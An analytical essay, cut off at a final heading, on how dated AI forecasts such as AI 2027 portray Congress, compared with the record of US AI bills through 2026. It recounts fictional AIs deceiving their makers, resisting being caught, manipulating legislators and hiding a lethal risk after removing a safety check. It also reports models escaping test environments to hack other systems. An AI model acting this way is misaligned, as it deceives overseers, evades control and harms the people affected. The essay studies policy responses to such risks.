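# How dated AI scenarios depict Congress, and how the depictions compare with the record

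## What a dated scenario is and how Congress can act on AI

A dated AI scenario is a forecast written as a story, with each event assigned to a particular month or year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read example, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the arrival of AI systems far more capable than any person. Congress has a small part in the story. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the press an internal memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers, and Congress responds with subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents. The President and the company make the decisions through a joint committee, which the White House sets up by amending a contract. Whether this is a fair guess about Congress depends on what it can do about AI and what it has done since 2023.

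### Why the authors commit to months

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by starting at the present day and repeatedly asking what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times before they had a story they found plausible, then wrote a second branch from the same premises with a more hopeful outcome. Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*. He meant it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas), but he admits in the post introducing *AI 2027* that he lost his nerve and stopped at 2026.

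Nobody can know in advance which month a leak will happen in. On the *AI 2027* website, the AI Futures Project concedes that its task is impossible, but defends the attempt by noting that the US military games out a war over Taiwan without knowing whether or how one would start. Writing out a full scenario forces authors to notice connections, because they have to decide how the government pays OpenBrain and what the opposition party does in the meantime. Dates let other people check the work years later. Alexander also wanted the scenario to be specific enough that readers who thought it wrong would write their own. Lunt responded with rival predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, reasoning that he could not fairly gloat at Christmas 2027 unless he had registered them first.

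With this much detail, a month or an institution in the story can be a weaker claim than it looks. In a note on how the Pentagon would finance its work with OpenBrain, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they are not at all confident in the type of contract they picked and chose one for the sake of concreteness. That contract later becomes the legal basis of the joint committee, which makes the largest decision in the story.

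In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely year, for an intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up in AI research once AI systems do the research). Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought an intelligence explosion was as likely as not, had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and Alexander suggested treating the story as something like an 80th-percentile fast case.

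For Congress, the pace of AI progress matters more than the starting year. In the story, AI systems take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. An ordinary bill would have little chance of becoming law in ten weeks, while five years would include two House elections and a presidential election. Whether Congress is too slow therefore depends partly on how fast AI advances, and a Congress that could not keep up with the story's 2027 might keep up if the same events stretched out to 2031.

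A probability forecast covers every route to an outcome, while a scenario follows one. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task. Assuming that science continues undisrupted, the researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. You can't tell from those figures who does what along the way. If a scenario contains ten events, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones occurred, all ten will occur only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Even a very good scenario is therefore probably wrong as a whole, and one event in the wrong month is weak evidence against it. It makes more sense to compare the kind of action, the order of events and who makes the final decision.

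Much of what scenario writers say about Congress is also a conditional forecast, which applies only if some earlier event happens. The subpoenas follow the leak of a memo, so if no memo leaks, no one can judge that prediction right or wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they are forecasting and do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, so Congress's marginal role in their story is not evidence that they want it to be marginal.

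### How Congress makes law, and what it can do without one

The Constitution gives the two chambers of Congress the power to make federal law. The House of Representatives has 435 members, who face election every two years, and the Senate has 100, two from each state, who serve six-year terms. Both chambers must pass the same text before a bill goes to the President, and a bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends has to start again.

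Committees do most of the sorting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, and its chair, who always comes from the majority party, picks the ones that get attention. At a hearing, members question invited witnesses. At a markup, they amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A bill can advance without a hearing, and a committee can hold a hearing on an issue without a bill before it. Members also use hearings to draw attention to a subject without committing anyone to a vote. At a House hearing on June 25, 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which a rogue AI army fights the last of humankind, and told his colleagues that the nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call (U.S. Congress, 2025).

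In the House, majority party leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor, and a united majority can then pass one quickly. In the Senate, a simple majority can pass a bill, but the rules don't let it end debate on one. Opponents can keep talking, or threaten to (a filibuster), until three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, vote to limit debate (cloture). In practice, 41 determined senators can stop most bills, including one that the House has passed and most of the Senate supports.

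The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service observes that Congress therefore typically has to accommodate the President's position earlier in the process. White House opposition can stop a bill before anyone votes on it.

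Congress can bypass parts of the usual process. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill on taxes and spending by simple majority. Senators can have provisions struck out if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, so reconciliation is poorly suited to safety rules. A must-pass bill is one that Congress passes nearly every year, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy. Members attach other measures to these bills, and the Senate mostly does not require amendments to concern the subject of the bill, so a few pages on AI can become law inside a defense bill without winning 60 votes on their own. Appropriations are the laws that allow federal agencies to spend money. Congress is supposed to pass them every year, and it can pass emergency appropriations outside that cycle in response to a crisis.

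Members can also press a company without passing legislation. An oversight letter is a written request for information, which the recipient may legally refuse. In the summer of 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published an oversight letter to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about a security incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The signatories complained that the company had not released the relevant logs, and called for oversight hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails. Another letter from the office asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, for hearings on AI, which the signatories could not schedule themselves because the majority sets the agenda. It cited three incidents in which models built by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had left a testing environment to hack someone else.

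The majority also largely controls subpoenas, so an election can matter more to an AI company than any single congressional letter. Axios' *What Jim learned for the week of March 28* (2026) reported, based on unattributed confidential conversations, that Democrats would direct oversight and subpoenas at AI and other industries if they won the House that November.

### Four assumptions and what would count as evidence

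Gridlock is the failure to pass a law that many members want, because the chambers, the parties or the President cannot agree on a text. The gridlock assumption about AI is that Congress will not enact a frontier law in time to matter. A frontier law is a federal statute that places binding safety duties on the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The absence of such a law is weak evidence of gridlock by itself. Good evidence would be a bill with substantial support in both parties that stalled at an identifiable point, such as a failed cloture vote or a veto. If hardly anyone sponsored the bill, the simpler explanation is that few members wanted it. In a single note, Kokotajlo and colleagues group together slowness, division, deference to the President and being out of the loop, but the evidence for each would be different. Evidence of deference,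 for example, would be members dropping a bill once the White House objected. An enacted frontier law would disprove the assumption, while AI laws on narrower subjects would only weaken it, by showing that the chambers can agree on some AI issues.

Another depiction is of members who question executives on camera and then don't legislate. Testing it requires a baseline, because most bills on any subject never get a committee markup. A long run of AI hearings with no markup of a related bill would support the depiction if the same committees were advancing bills on other subjects at the time. A provision in an enacted law that can be traced to hearing testimony would count against it. The period studied has to be longer than one Congress, because a hearing in one may lead to legislation in the next.

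The assumption about oversight letters is that Congress goes no further than sending them. After an AI incident, members ask the company for information, the company shares as much as it likes, and the matter ends there. Unanswered letters with no subpoena to follow would support this assumption. A letter that led to a subpoena or a bill would count against it. So would a company releasing documents because members had asked, though the cause is hard to establish when journalists and regulators are requesting the same documents. In *AI 2027*, Congress goes straight to subpoenas. If the record contains many letters and few subpoenas, *AI 2027* if anything overstates how far Congress goes.

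Scenario writers expect Congress to act quickly only on emergency appropriations. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, Congress approves payments to displaced workers similar to the COVID payments. This assumes that legislators who cannot agree on rules can still agree on spending. The evidence for this has to come largely from earlier emergencies. The relevant facts are how many weeks passed between the shock and the law, and whether the money came with new duties for industry. A crisis in which the spending bill stalled would count against the assumption. Outside reconciliation, an emergency appropriation faces the same 60-vote threshold in the Senate as a frontier AI law. If Congress passes emergency appropriations but never a frontier AI law, the threshold cannot be the whole explanation, and members' disagreement about the substance must explain more of the difference.

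### Action, inaction and omission

In a dated scenario, an author can predict that Congress will act, predict that it will fail to act, or leave it out. The subpoenas of October 2027 are a prediction of action, and after a comparable leak anyone could check whether committees issued some. The note in which Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why Congress cannot stop OpenBrain is a prediction of inaction. It is easier to refute, because a single frontier law with real force, passed before the month in question, would be enough.

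An omission here means that a scenario doesn't mention Congress, which is different from predicting that Congress will do nothing. Authors leave things out to save room. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, say they expect OpenBrain to release models more often than their story shows, but skip the extra releases for brevity. A chapter that leaves out Congress should be read the same way, since members will presumably spend that month holding hearings and arguing over spending bills anyway.

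Sometimes, though, a scenario that doesn't mention Congress still implies that Congress did nothing, because a later event could not happen otherwise. In *AI 2027*, for example, a joint committee controls the company's AI under a contract. In the slowdown ending, the committee is still in control in the autumn of 2028, so no statute can have ended that control by then. One way to tell whether a silence implies inaction is to insert a plausible act of Congress into the silent month and see whether the next chapter still makes sense. Most chapters would still make sense after a hearing. But a law that required a federal license before OpenBrain could run its newest model internally would mean rewriting everything after it.

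## What the scenarios say about Congress

The full text of *AI 2027*, including the notes, both endings and the appendices, uses the word "Congress" fourteen times and "Congressional" once. Seven of these fifteen uses are in the story and its notes, and the other eight are in one appendix about who might control superintelligent AI after the story ends. The text mentions legislators, subpoenas and a senator once each, and never uses the word "Senate". The word "law" appears mostly where Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss whether AIs will obey it. They name one federal statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a President direct private industry for national defense. Nobody in the story introduces a bill to regulate AI.

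Seven mentions are few for a story that runs from 2025 to 2030, and they do not all point the same way.

### Before the leak

*AI 2027* first mentions Congress in its account of February 2027, when OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US AI Safety Institute. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which the scenario calls "basically the only actor that can stop them now". A note to that sentence gives the reasons Congress couldn't: it is too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too out of the loop. The scenario also lists favors that the White House can do for the company, such as cutting red tape, helping with security and preempting state legislation. The last is odd because preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, usually runs through Congress. An administration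 can get some of the way alone, through agency rules or lawsuits against states. The scenario doesn't specify the method, but if it means a statute, Congress must have passed one that helped OpenBrain.

In AI 2027, the people who know what Agent-2 can do in January 2027 include 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials. Of the officials, 15 are from the White House, 10 each are from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 are from the AI Safety Institute. The list includes no members of Congress or congressional aides, who know less about Agent-2 than the Chinese spies inside the company do.

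In February a staffer drafts a memo for the President with options that range from business as usual to full nationalization. The President's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, talk him out of nationalizing the company, and he adds security requirements to its Pentagon contract instead. Nobody in the scene suggests asking Congress to do anything.

In *AI 2027*, the trailing AI companies see by July that they are losing and push for immediate regulations to slow OpenBrain, but they are too late because OpenBrain has enough support from the President. *AI 2027* doesn't specify whether the rivals lobbied Congress, the agencies or both, and the President's support is the only reason it gives for their failure. Read literally, this means that a President who backs the company is enough to stop regulation, whatever Congress thinks. In the same month, OpenBrain releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini.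 An outside evaluator retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs through designing one. OpenBrain's net approval rating is −35%. One would expect hearings in such a month. The scenario describes none, though its next chapter would read the same if some had taken place.

August is similar. The White House knows that AI is unpopular, so it placates the public with job training programs and unemployment insurance and points to the booming stock market. The scenario doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this involves Congress. States pay ordinary unemployment insurance under existing law, so a rise in claims needs no vote in Congress. A large new training program or a longer period of benefits would normally need money from Congress, which usually spends most of August in recess. Most likely, the authors weren't thinking about where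 the money came from.

### October 2027 and the two endings

After the *New York Times* publishes the leaked memo, the tech industry and the intelligence agencies argue that America is in an arms race it has to win. Congress is not persuaded, and it subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the team responsible for keeping the AI under control. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. This is the only point in the story where Congress defies both the industry and the administration.

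The White House responds by amending a contract to create the joint committee, and tells the public that much-needed oversight is now in place. Kokotajlo and colleagues never mention the subpoenas again. Nobody testifies or refuses to, and no committee drafts a bill. The scene therefore combines two of the four assumptions, that Congress goes further than sending letters and that its investigation produces no law.

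In AI 2027, congressional committees subpoena administration officials in October 2027. Since the majority largely controls subpoenas, the plausibility of this depends on the outcome of the November 2026 midterm elections. The chapter on late 2026 covers the stock market, the job market for junior software engineers and a 10,000-person protest in Washington, but not the midterms. If the opposition holds at least one chamber, the subpoenas are unsurprising. If the President's party holds both, AI 2027 is making the much bolder prediction that his own party's committee chairs would investigate him.

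The story splits here. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model, Agent-4, and Congress does nothing further as an institution. China offers major concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public favors negotiating, but the President refuses. In December 2027 the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5, a superhuman system that is secretly working against its makers. It gives them excellent advice and helps them trade favors. For example, it mentions that a senator wants something and suggests that she might go along with the plan in return.

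In AI 2027, members of Congress become an AI's clients, rather than being deadlocked or performing for the cameras, and none of the four assumptions covers this. AI 2027 states in an appendix on persuasion that its plot doesn't depend on superhuman charm, and would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, it is forecasting that competent ordinary lobbying could end the October revolt by the December holidays, when politics in the story has become friendlier and less partisan. That is quick, given that a fifth of the public had just named AI as the country's biggest problem.

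In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and Congress passes the payments to displaced workers at this point. Just before the payments, *AI 2027* describes a divided public. Some people want AI shut down, others want to race faster, and activists are calling for a universal basic income or for open-source AI. People can't agree on an exact complaint, but the mood is turning against AI. *AI 2027* doesn't explain the connection, though the order suggests that Congress can pass payments while the public disagrees about rules. The payments pass without mass unemployment. In October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, and the unemployment rate has risen by only about one point in a year.

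One of two later scenes in this ending that involve Congress is set in March 2028. The joint committee has an AI that could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and its members disagree about whom to lend it to. They give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because they fear whistleblowers. They also expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee decided the election. Congress doesn't act, but this is the only time in the story that the prospect of its reaction changes a decision.

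In September 2028, at town halls during the presidential campaign, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He alludes to a committee of experts but gives no details. His opponent wants AI under congressional control, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. Eleven months after the subpoenas, voters still can't find out from a candidate exactly who is in charge, so the investigation can't have made much public.

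Congress plays its largest part in the appendix that holds the other eight mentions. The appendix discusses whether the committee would eventually give up its power and describes one way this could happen. A committee member who favors democracy alerts the press or Congress, and Congress demands that a more democratic body, such as Congress itself, control the AIs. Congress couldn't do much if all the AIs in government, industry and the military opposed it. But if the committee is split, neither side can use the AIs against the other, and Congress could have real influence. Control might then spread from the committee to Congress and from there back to the public. The argument for going through Congress is that a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. And if some members wanted to keep the power for themselves, others could delay them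 until the next election.

The forecast depends on a split committee and a member willing to talk, and the authors think the real struggle would most likely have happened in 2028, since the AI could see all of this coming. Still, in it, control passes from one company back to the voters through Congress, which could do nothing in February 2027.

### Scenes that would normally need a vote

Several of the largest events in *AI 2027* would ordinarily involve Congress, and Kokotajlo and colleagues leave it out of all of them.

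In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. A note explains that the companies' leaders cooperate, accept token payments and don't sue because they get positions in the merged project. An earlier note calls the same move a huge political and legal nightmare if the chief executives resist. Neither note mentions that Congress wrote the act and that most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, so the scene assumes a renewal. Congress also gave the Pentagon its authority for the flexible kind of contract that OpenBrain signs. The President in the story can act without Congress in 2027 largely because earlier Congresses gave him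 the legal powers he uses.

In one scenario, the US and China both announce special economic zones in early 2028 so that AIs can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. Much of the US red tape comes from federal statutes, such as those on environmental review and workplace safety. Presidents can waive some requirements, but a general exemption would normally take another statute.

The biggest gap is the lack of a Senate vote on the treaty of July 2028, in which the US and China agree to replace their AI chips with chips that can run only a jointly designed, treaty-abiding AI. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, which is harder to reach than the 60 votes for ending a filibuster. Presidents often avoid this vote by making an executive agreement instead. The July deal may be one of those, although the scenario calls it a treaty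 throughout. Chip factories are already converting in August, and the rest of the ending would not work if the Senate had rejected the treaty in July. The scenario therefore implies either that at least two-thirds of the senators present approved an arms deal with China during a presidential campaign, or that the President didn't ask for their approval.

Spending also continues in the background. By May 2028 both parties are promising a basic income to anyone who loses a job. By October, politicians with AI advisers are showing "an uncharacteristic generosity" toward people who have lost out, and by 2029 many people live on a generous basic income. Such programs need annual appropriations or a permanent law. Congress would have to pass a great deal of legislation in this ending, nearly all of it about money.

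### A version in which Congress passes a law

The same research group, the AI Futures Project, has since written a scenario in which Congress does regulate. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the 2027 dates but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each about a month behind. In another change, Agent-4 fights back when it is about to be caught.

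In May and June 2027, a hospital network has NeuroMorph's AI, Neuro-2, update the software in its medication dispensers. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely triggers. Under heavy load, the system lets extra doses through, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers read the logs and find that the AI had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers. Protests break out in several states, where people are already angry about unemployment, and NeuroMorph withdraws the model.

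Congress then passes "a long-debated bill" that requires the leading AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for national security evaluations. The bill also authorizes $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. The weights requirement counts as a frontier law and contradicts the gridlock assumption. It passes shortly before July 2027, the month when the rivals in *AI 2027* call for regulation without success.

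The AI Futures Project lists a somewhat more competent US government reaction to the speed-up in AI research among its minor departures from *AI 2027*. The law is therefore partly an assumption built into the scenario, which makes it weaker evidence of a changed forecast. The details of the scene are still informative. Here people have died and a log records what the AI knew, whereas in *AI 2027* Congress has only a memo in which researchers explain why they are worried. The bill also existed before the deaths. "Long-debated" implies that members had spent months or years on the text, so the crisis only had to win enough votes to pass it.

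The law doesn't change much. In the next chapter, all three companies are still racing. The $1.5 billion is less than half a percent of the $400 billion a year that companies spend on data centers in *AI 2027* by early 2026, and authorizing money isn't the same as appropriating it. In October a whistleblower leaks the Agent-4 memo, as in the earlier scenario. This time the President issues an executive order requiring OpenBrain's and Elaris's models to test each other for hidden goals and the companies to hand over the models' complete memories and logs. The Department of Energy presides, which fits its role under the new law, but the scenario attributes the order to the President alone. The White House and selected congressional committees receive the full report. The President decides to shut down Agent-4, and in November he uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing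 power to Elaris.

The two scenarios treat the leak differently. In *AI 2027*, a Congress that has passed nothing answers the memo with subpoenas. In the 2026 scenario, a Congress that has already passed a law gets a copy of the evaluation, but its reaction is not described. The omission may reflect a view that legislation and oversight are substitutes, or it may be due to limited space, since the whole piece is only about 6,000 words long. Congress doesn't decide what happens to the dangerous AI in either scenario. The joint committee votes on it in *AI 2027*, and the President orders the shutdown in the 2026 scenario.

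### Congress as paymaster

In *The Project*, the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts that the national security state will step in and that the US will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks no startup can handle superintelligence, and he expects the endgame to take place in a SCIF, a secure room for classified work. He begins with common AI governance proposals, including a public cloud for academics and the safety standards and frontier-system licenses that would make up a frontier law. He calls these proposals well-intentioned, then turns to the government project.

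In Aschenbrenner's forecast, Congress supplies the money. A report card on the essay by Stock Alarm (2026), a stock-alert service, summarizes the prediction as a consortium like the Manhattan Project, in which the leading labs voluntarily merge under federal coordination, their researchers need security clearances, and Congress appropriates trillions. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) also checked for "Congressional trillions" and found no sign of them by May 21, 2026. The labs hadn't merged either, and the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of the deadlines run to 2027–28, so the forecast can still come true.

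Dubach treats the trillions in Aschenbrenner's scenario as a political prescription, while Stock Alarm treats them as a prediction. If Aschenbrenner was recommending the spending, its absence means that Congress hasn't taken his advice, not that his forecast failed. Either way, the sum is far larger than any in the other scenarios, and Congress would be spending it on a project that most of its members could not inspect.

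The best-known scenario from finance is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research and Alap Shah published in February 2026 as a memo dated June 2028. In the story, the S&P 500 has dropped 38%, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and unemployment stands at 10.2%, according to Vonng's (2026) retelling. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction", so it would be unfair to count it as wrong if there is no crash in 2028. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, disputed the economics within days.

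In the memo, unemployment is above 10%, and it is easy to imagine Congress sending out checks at that level. In *AI 2027*, Congress sends them while unemployment is still well within its historic range, which is a much stronger claim about how readily Congress spends.

### The depictions side by side

The table covers the scenes above in which Congress acts, fails to act or is absent where a reader might expect it. The middle columns list what happens separately from the assumption it supports, because the same scene can support one assumption and undercut another.

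| Scenario | Date of scene | What Congress does | Assumption | Stated or omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | February 2027 | Cannot stop OpenBrain | Gridlock, with deference to the President | Stated, in a note |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | July 2027 | Nothing; rivals' push for regulation comes too late | Gridlock, if the rivals went to Congress at all | Omitted |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | August 2027 | Nothing; the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance | Emergency money, if the programs are new | Omitted |
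| Kokotajlo and colleagues | October 2027 | Issues subpoenas; many members want AI stopped | Goes beyond letters; investigation without law | Subpoenas stated, lack of a law omitted |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | December 2027 | Leading members take advice from Agent-5 | None of the four: members as targets of influence | Stated |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Late 2027 | Passes a few payments to displaced workers | Emergency money | Stated |
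| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | November 2027 | Nothing; the President uses the Defense Production Act | None of the four: the President uses powers from an old statute | Omitted |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | March 2028 | Nothing, but the committee fears its reaction | None of the four: Congress as a deterrent | Stated |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | July 2028 | Nothing; the US agrees to a treaty with China | Contradicts gridlock if the Senate voted | Omitted |
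| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | September 2028 | Has no control over the AIs; a candidate calls it too slow | Gridlock | Stated, by a character |
| AI Futures Project | May–June 2027 | Requires companies to share model weights; authorizes $1.5 billion | Contradicts gridlock; also money after a crisis | Stated |
| AI Futures Project | Late October 2027 | Selected committees receive a report; the President decides | Deference to the President | Report stated, reaction omitted |
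| Situational Awareness, as Stock Alarm summarizes it | 2027–2028 | Appropriates trillions for a government AI project | Emergency money, on a vast scale | Stated |

No row contains an oversight letter, although letters that achieve nothing are a common picture of Congress. In the scenarios, Congress either does nothing or takes stronger action. Public hearings are also missing, although subpoenas imply them. The scenarios probably omit both because neither would advance the plot. The money assumption is the most widely shared, appearing in some form in all three scenarios.

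### Why the authors give Congress a small part

Secrecy is the main reason Congress doesn't act sooner in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house, and in May 2027, when the Pentagon contract makes security clearances compulsory, some employees who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs because the project fears they would become whistleblowers. Members of Congress can't object while they don't know what is happening, but they act within the month once they find out. This suggests that a duty to keep Congress informed would change the story more than faster procedures would. The 2026 scenario is some evidence against that, because its committees get the full report and the President still makes the decision.

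Speed is the more familiar reason. By October 2027 in the story, researchers are warning that years of progress are happening in weeks, and the committee votes that same month on whether to keep using Agent-4. An ordinary bill couldn't pass in that time. Starting later wouldn't help much, because the AI Futures Project expects many of the same dynamics if its story took place in 2030 or 2035. But the hospital scene shows that Congress can act much faster in a crisis if it has drafted and debated a bill beforehand.

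Division and deference are the weakest parts of the explanation, at least as written. Kokotajlo and colleagues assert both in the February note but never show a bill failing because the parties disagree, or a member backing down because the President objected. In the October scene, Congress instead rejects the administration's arguments and subpoenas its officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that the note applies to February, when there was no scandal, and that members are more willing to defy a President once the public is angry. That is plausible, but if a leak can end deference, they need another reason why no law follows in November.

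*AI 2027* may explain Congress's inaction through executive power, which it illustrates more fully than any of the reasons in the note. The President already has a contract that he can amend and a statute that he can use against the other companies. He doesn't need to ask for a new law to take control of OpenBrain, and any bill that reached his desk would compete with an arrangement he already runs. In the story, that arrangement puts him and several of his allies on the committee that controls the AIs, and his Vice President tells voters that Congress would be too slow.

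## Gridlock: which AI bills became law and which did not

A scenario writer who describes gridlock on AI can mean that Congress passes no AI laws at all, or only that it passes none binding the developers of the most capable models. Congress has enacted AI laws since 2023, so the broader claim is false. Members have also put forward at least seven proposals to bind those developers, and none had become law by early December 2026. The reasons matter for judging the scenarios, because a bill that ran out of time could pass in a later year, which is unlikely for a bill that hardly anyone wanted.

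### Frontier proposals from 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework for regulating AI. They proposed that companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, should need a license from an independent oversight body, and that people harmed by AI should be able to sue. The framework only listed what a bill should contain, and the senators didn't turn it into a bill during that Congress. Congress therefore had no bill from them to amend or vote on, so the framework's failure is weak evidence of gridlock.

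Four other senators proposed a narrower approach in April 2024. Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent) wanted federal oversight of only the most powerful future models, and only for extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They did not specify who should do the overseeing. In December 2024, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department. The bill came too late for a committee to act on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the day Romney left the Senate.

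Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on September 29, 2025, this time with a full bill. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would set up a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced AI systems. The evaluations would cover national security, civil liberties and labor protections. Developers would have to submit information about a system before deploying it, according to a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, noted that the proposal came as President Trump was turning away from his predecessor's safety-centered approach to AI. A year later the two senators were still asking for a vote on the bill. No other bill in the record is as close to the law in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, in which the Department of Energy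 also evaluates frontier models.

### The bills of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered federal research funding, cybersecurity, classroom curriculum, teacher training, workforce programs and safety rules for the largest models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House would have had to send the draft to as many as eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up by subject.

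They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As Saxena describes it, the bill would require companies that train frontier models to disclose safety incidents and details about the models, plan for severe risks, and let independent organizations check their work. Larger developers would have heavier duties than smaller ones, and companies that only use other firms' models would have the lightest.

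The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use matters for the scenarios because OpenBrain, in *AI 2027*, keeps its best models in-house, so rules that applied only to public releases would miss them. In exchange for these duties, the bill would, for three years, preempt state laws on how companies build AI models. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

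Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act at about the same time. It came days after an OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. The bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill in the Senate in mid-September.

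The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

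The bill defines superintelligence broadly. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these is enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face may already qualify, and the ban would apply to existing models. Even some people who want regulation had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for a more measured approach.

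September was also the most promising month so far for the other bills. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly voiced fears about the companies' products, and the heads of both companies had agreed that the industry should slow down. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating a safety bill that they might introduce within a week. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, people close to the talks thought it was the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the midterms. Thune's involvement made the effort more serious because, as majority leader, he decides what the Senate takes up.

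Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their own bill, arguing that recent attacks by rogue AI agents had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) first reported the letter, which didn't lead to a vote. On September 15, Thune still hadn't released the text of the bill he was negotiating and told reporters that he would see whether it got any traction. House Speaker Johnson signaled that the House wouldn't act on AI before its six-week recess, which would last until after Election Day.

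### What Congress did pass

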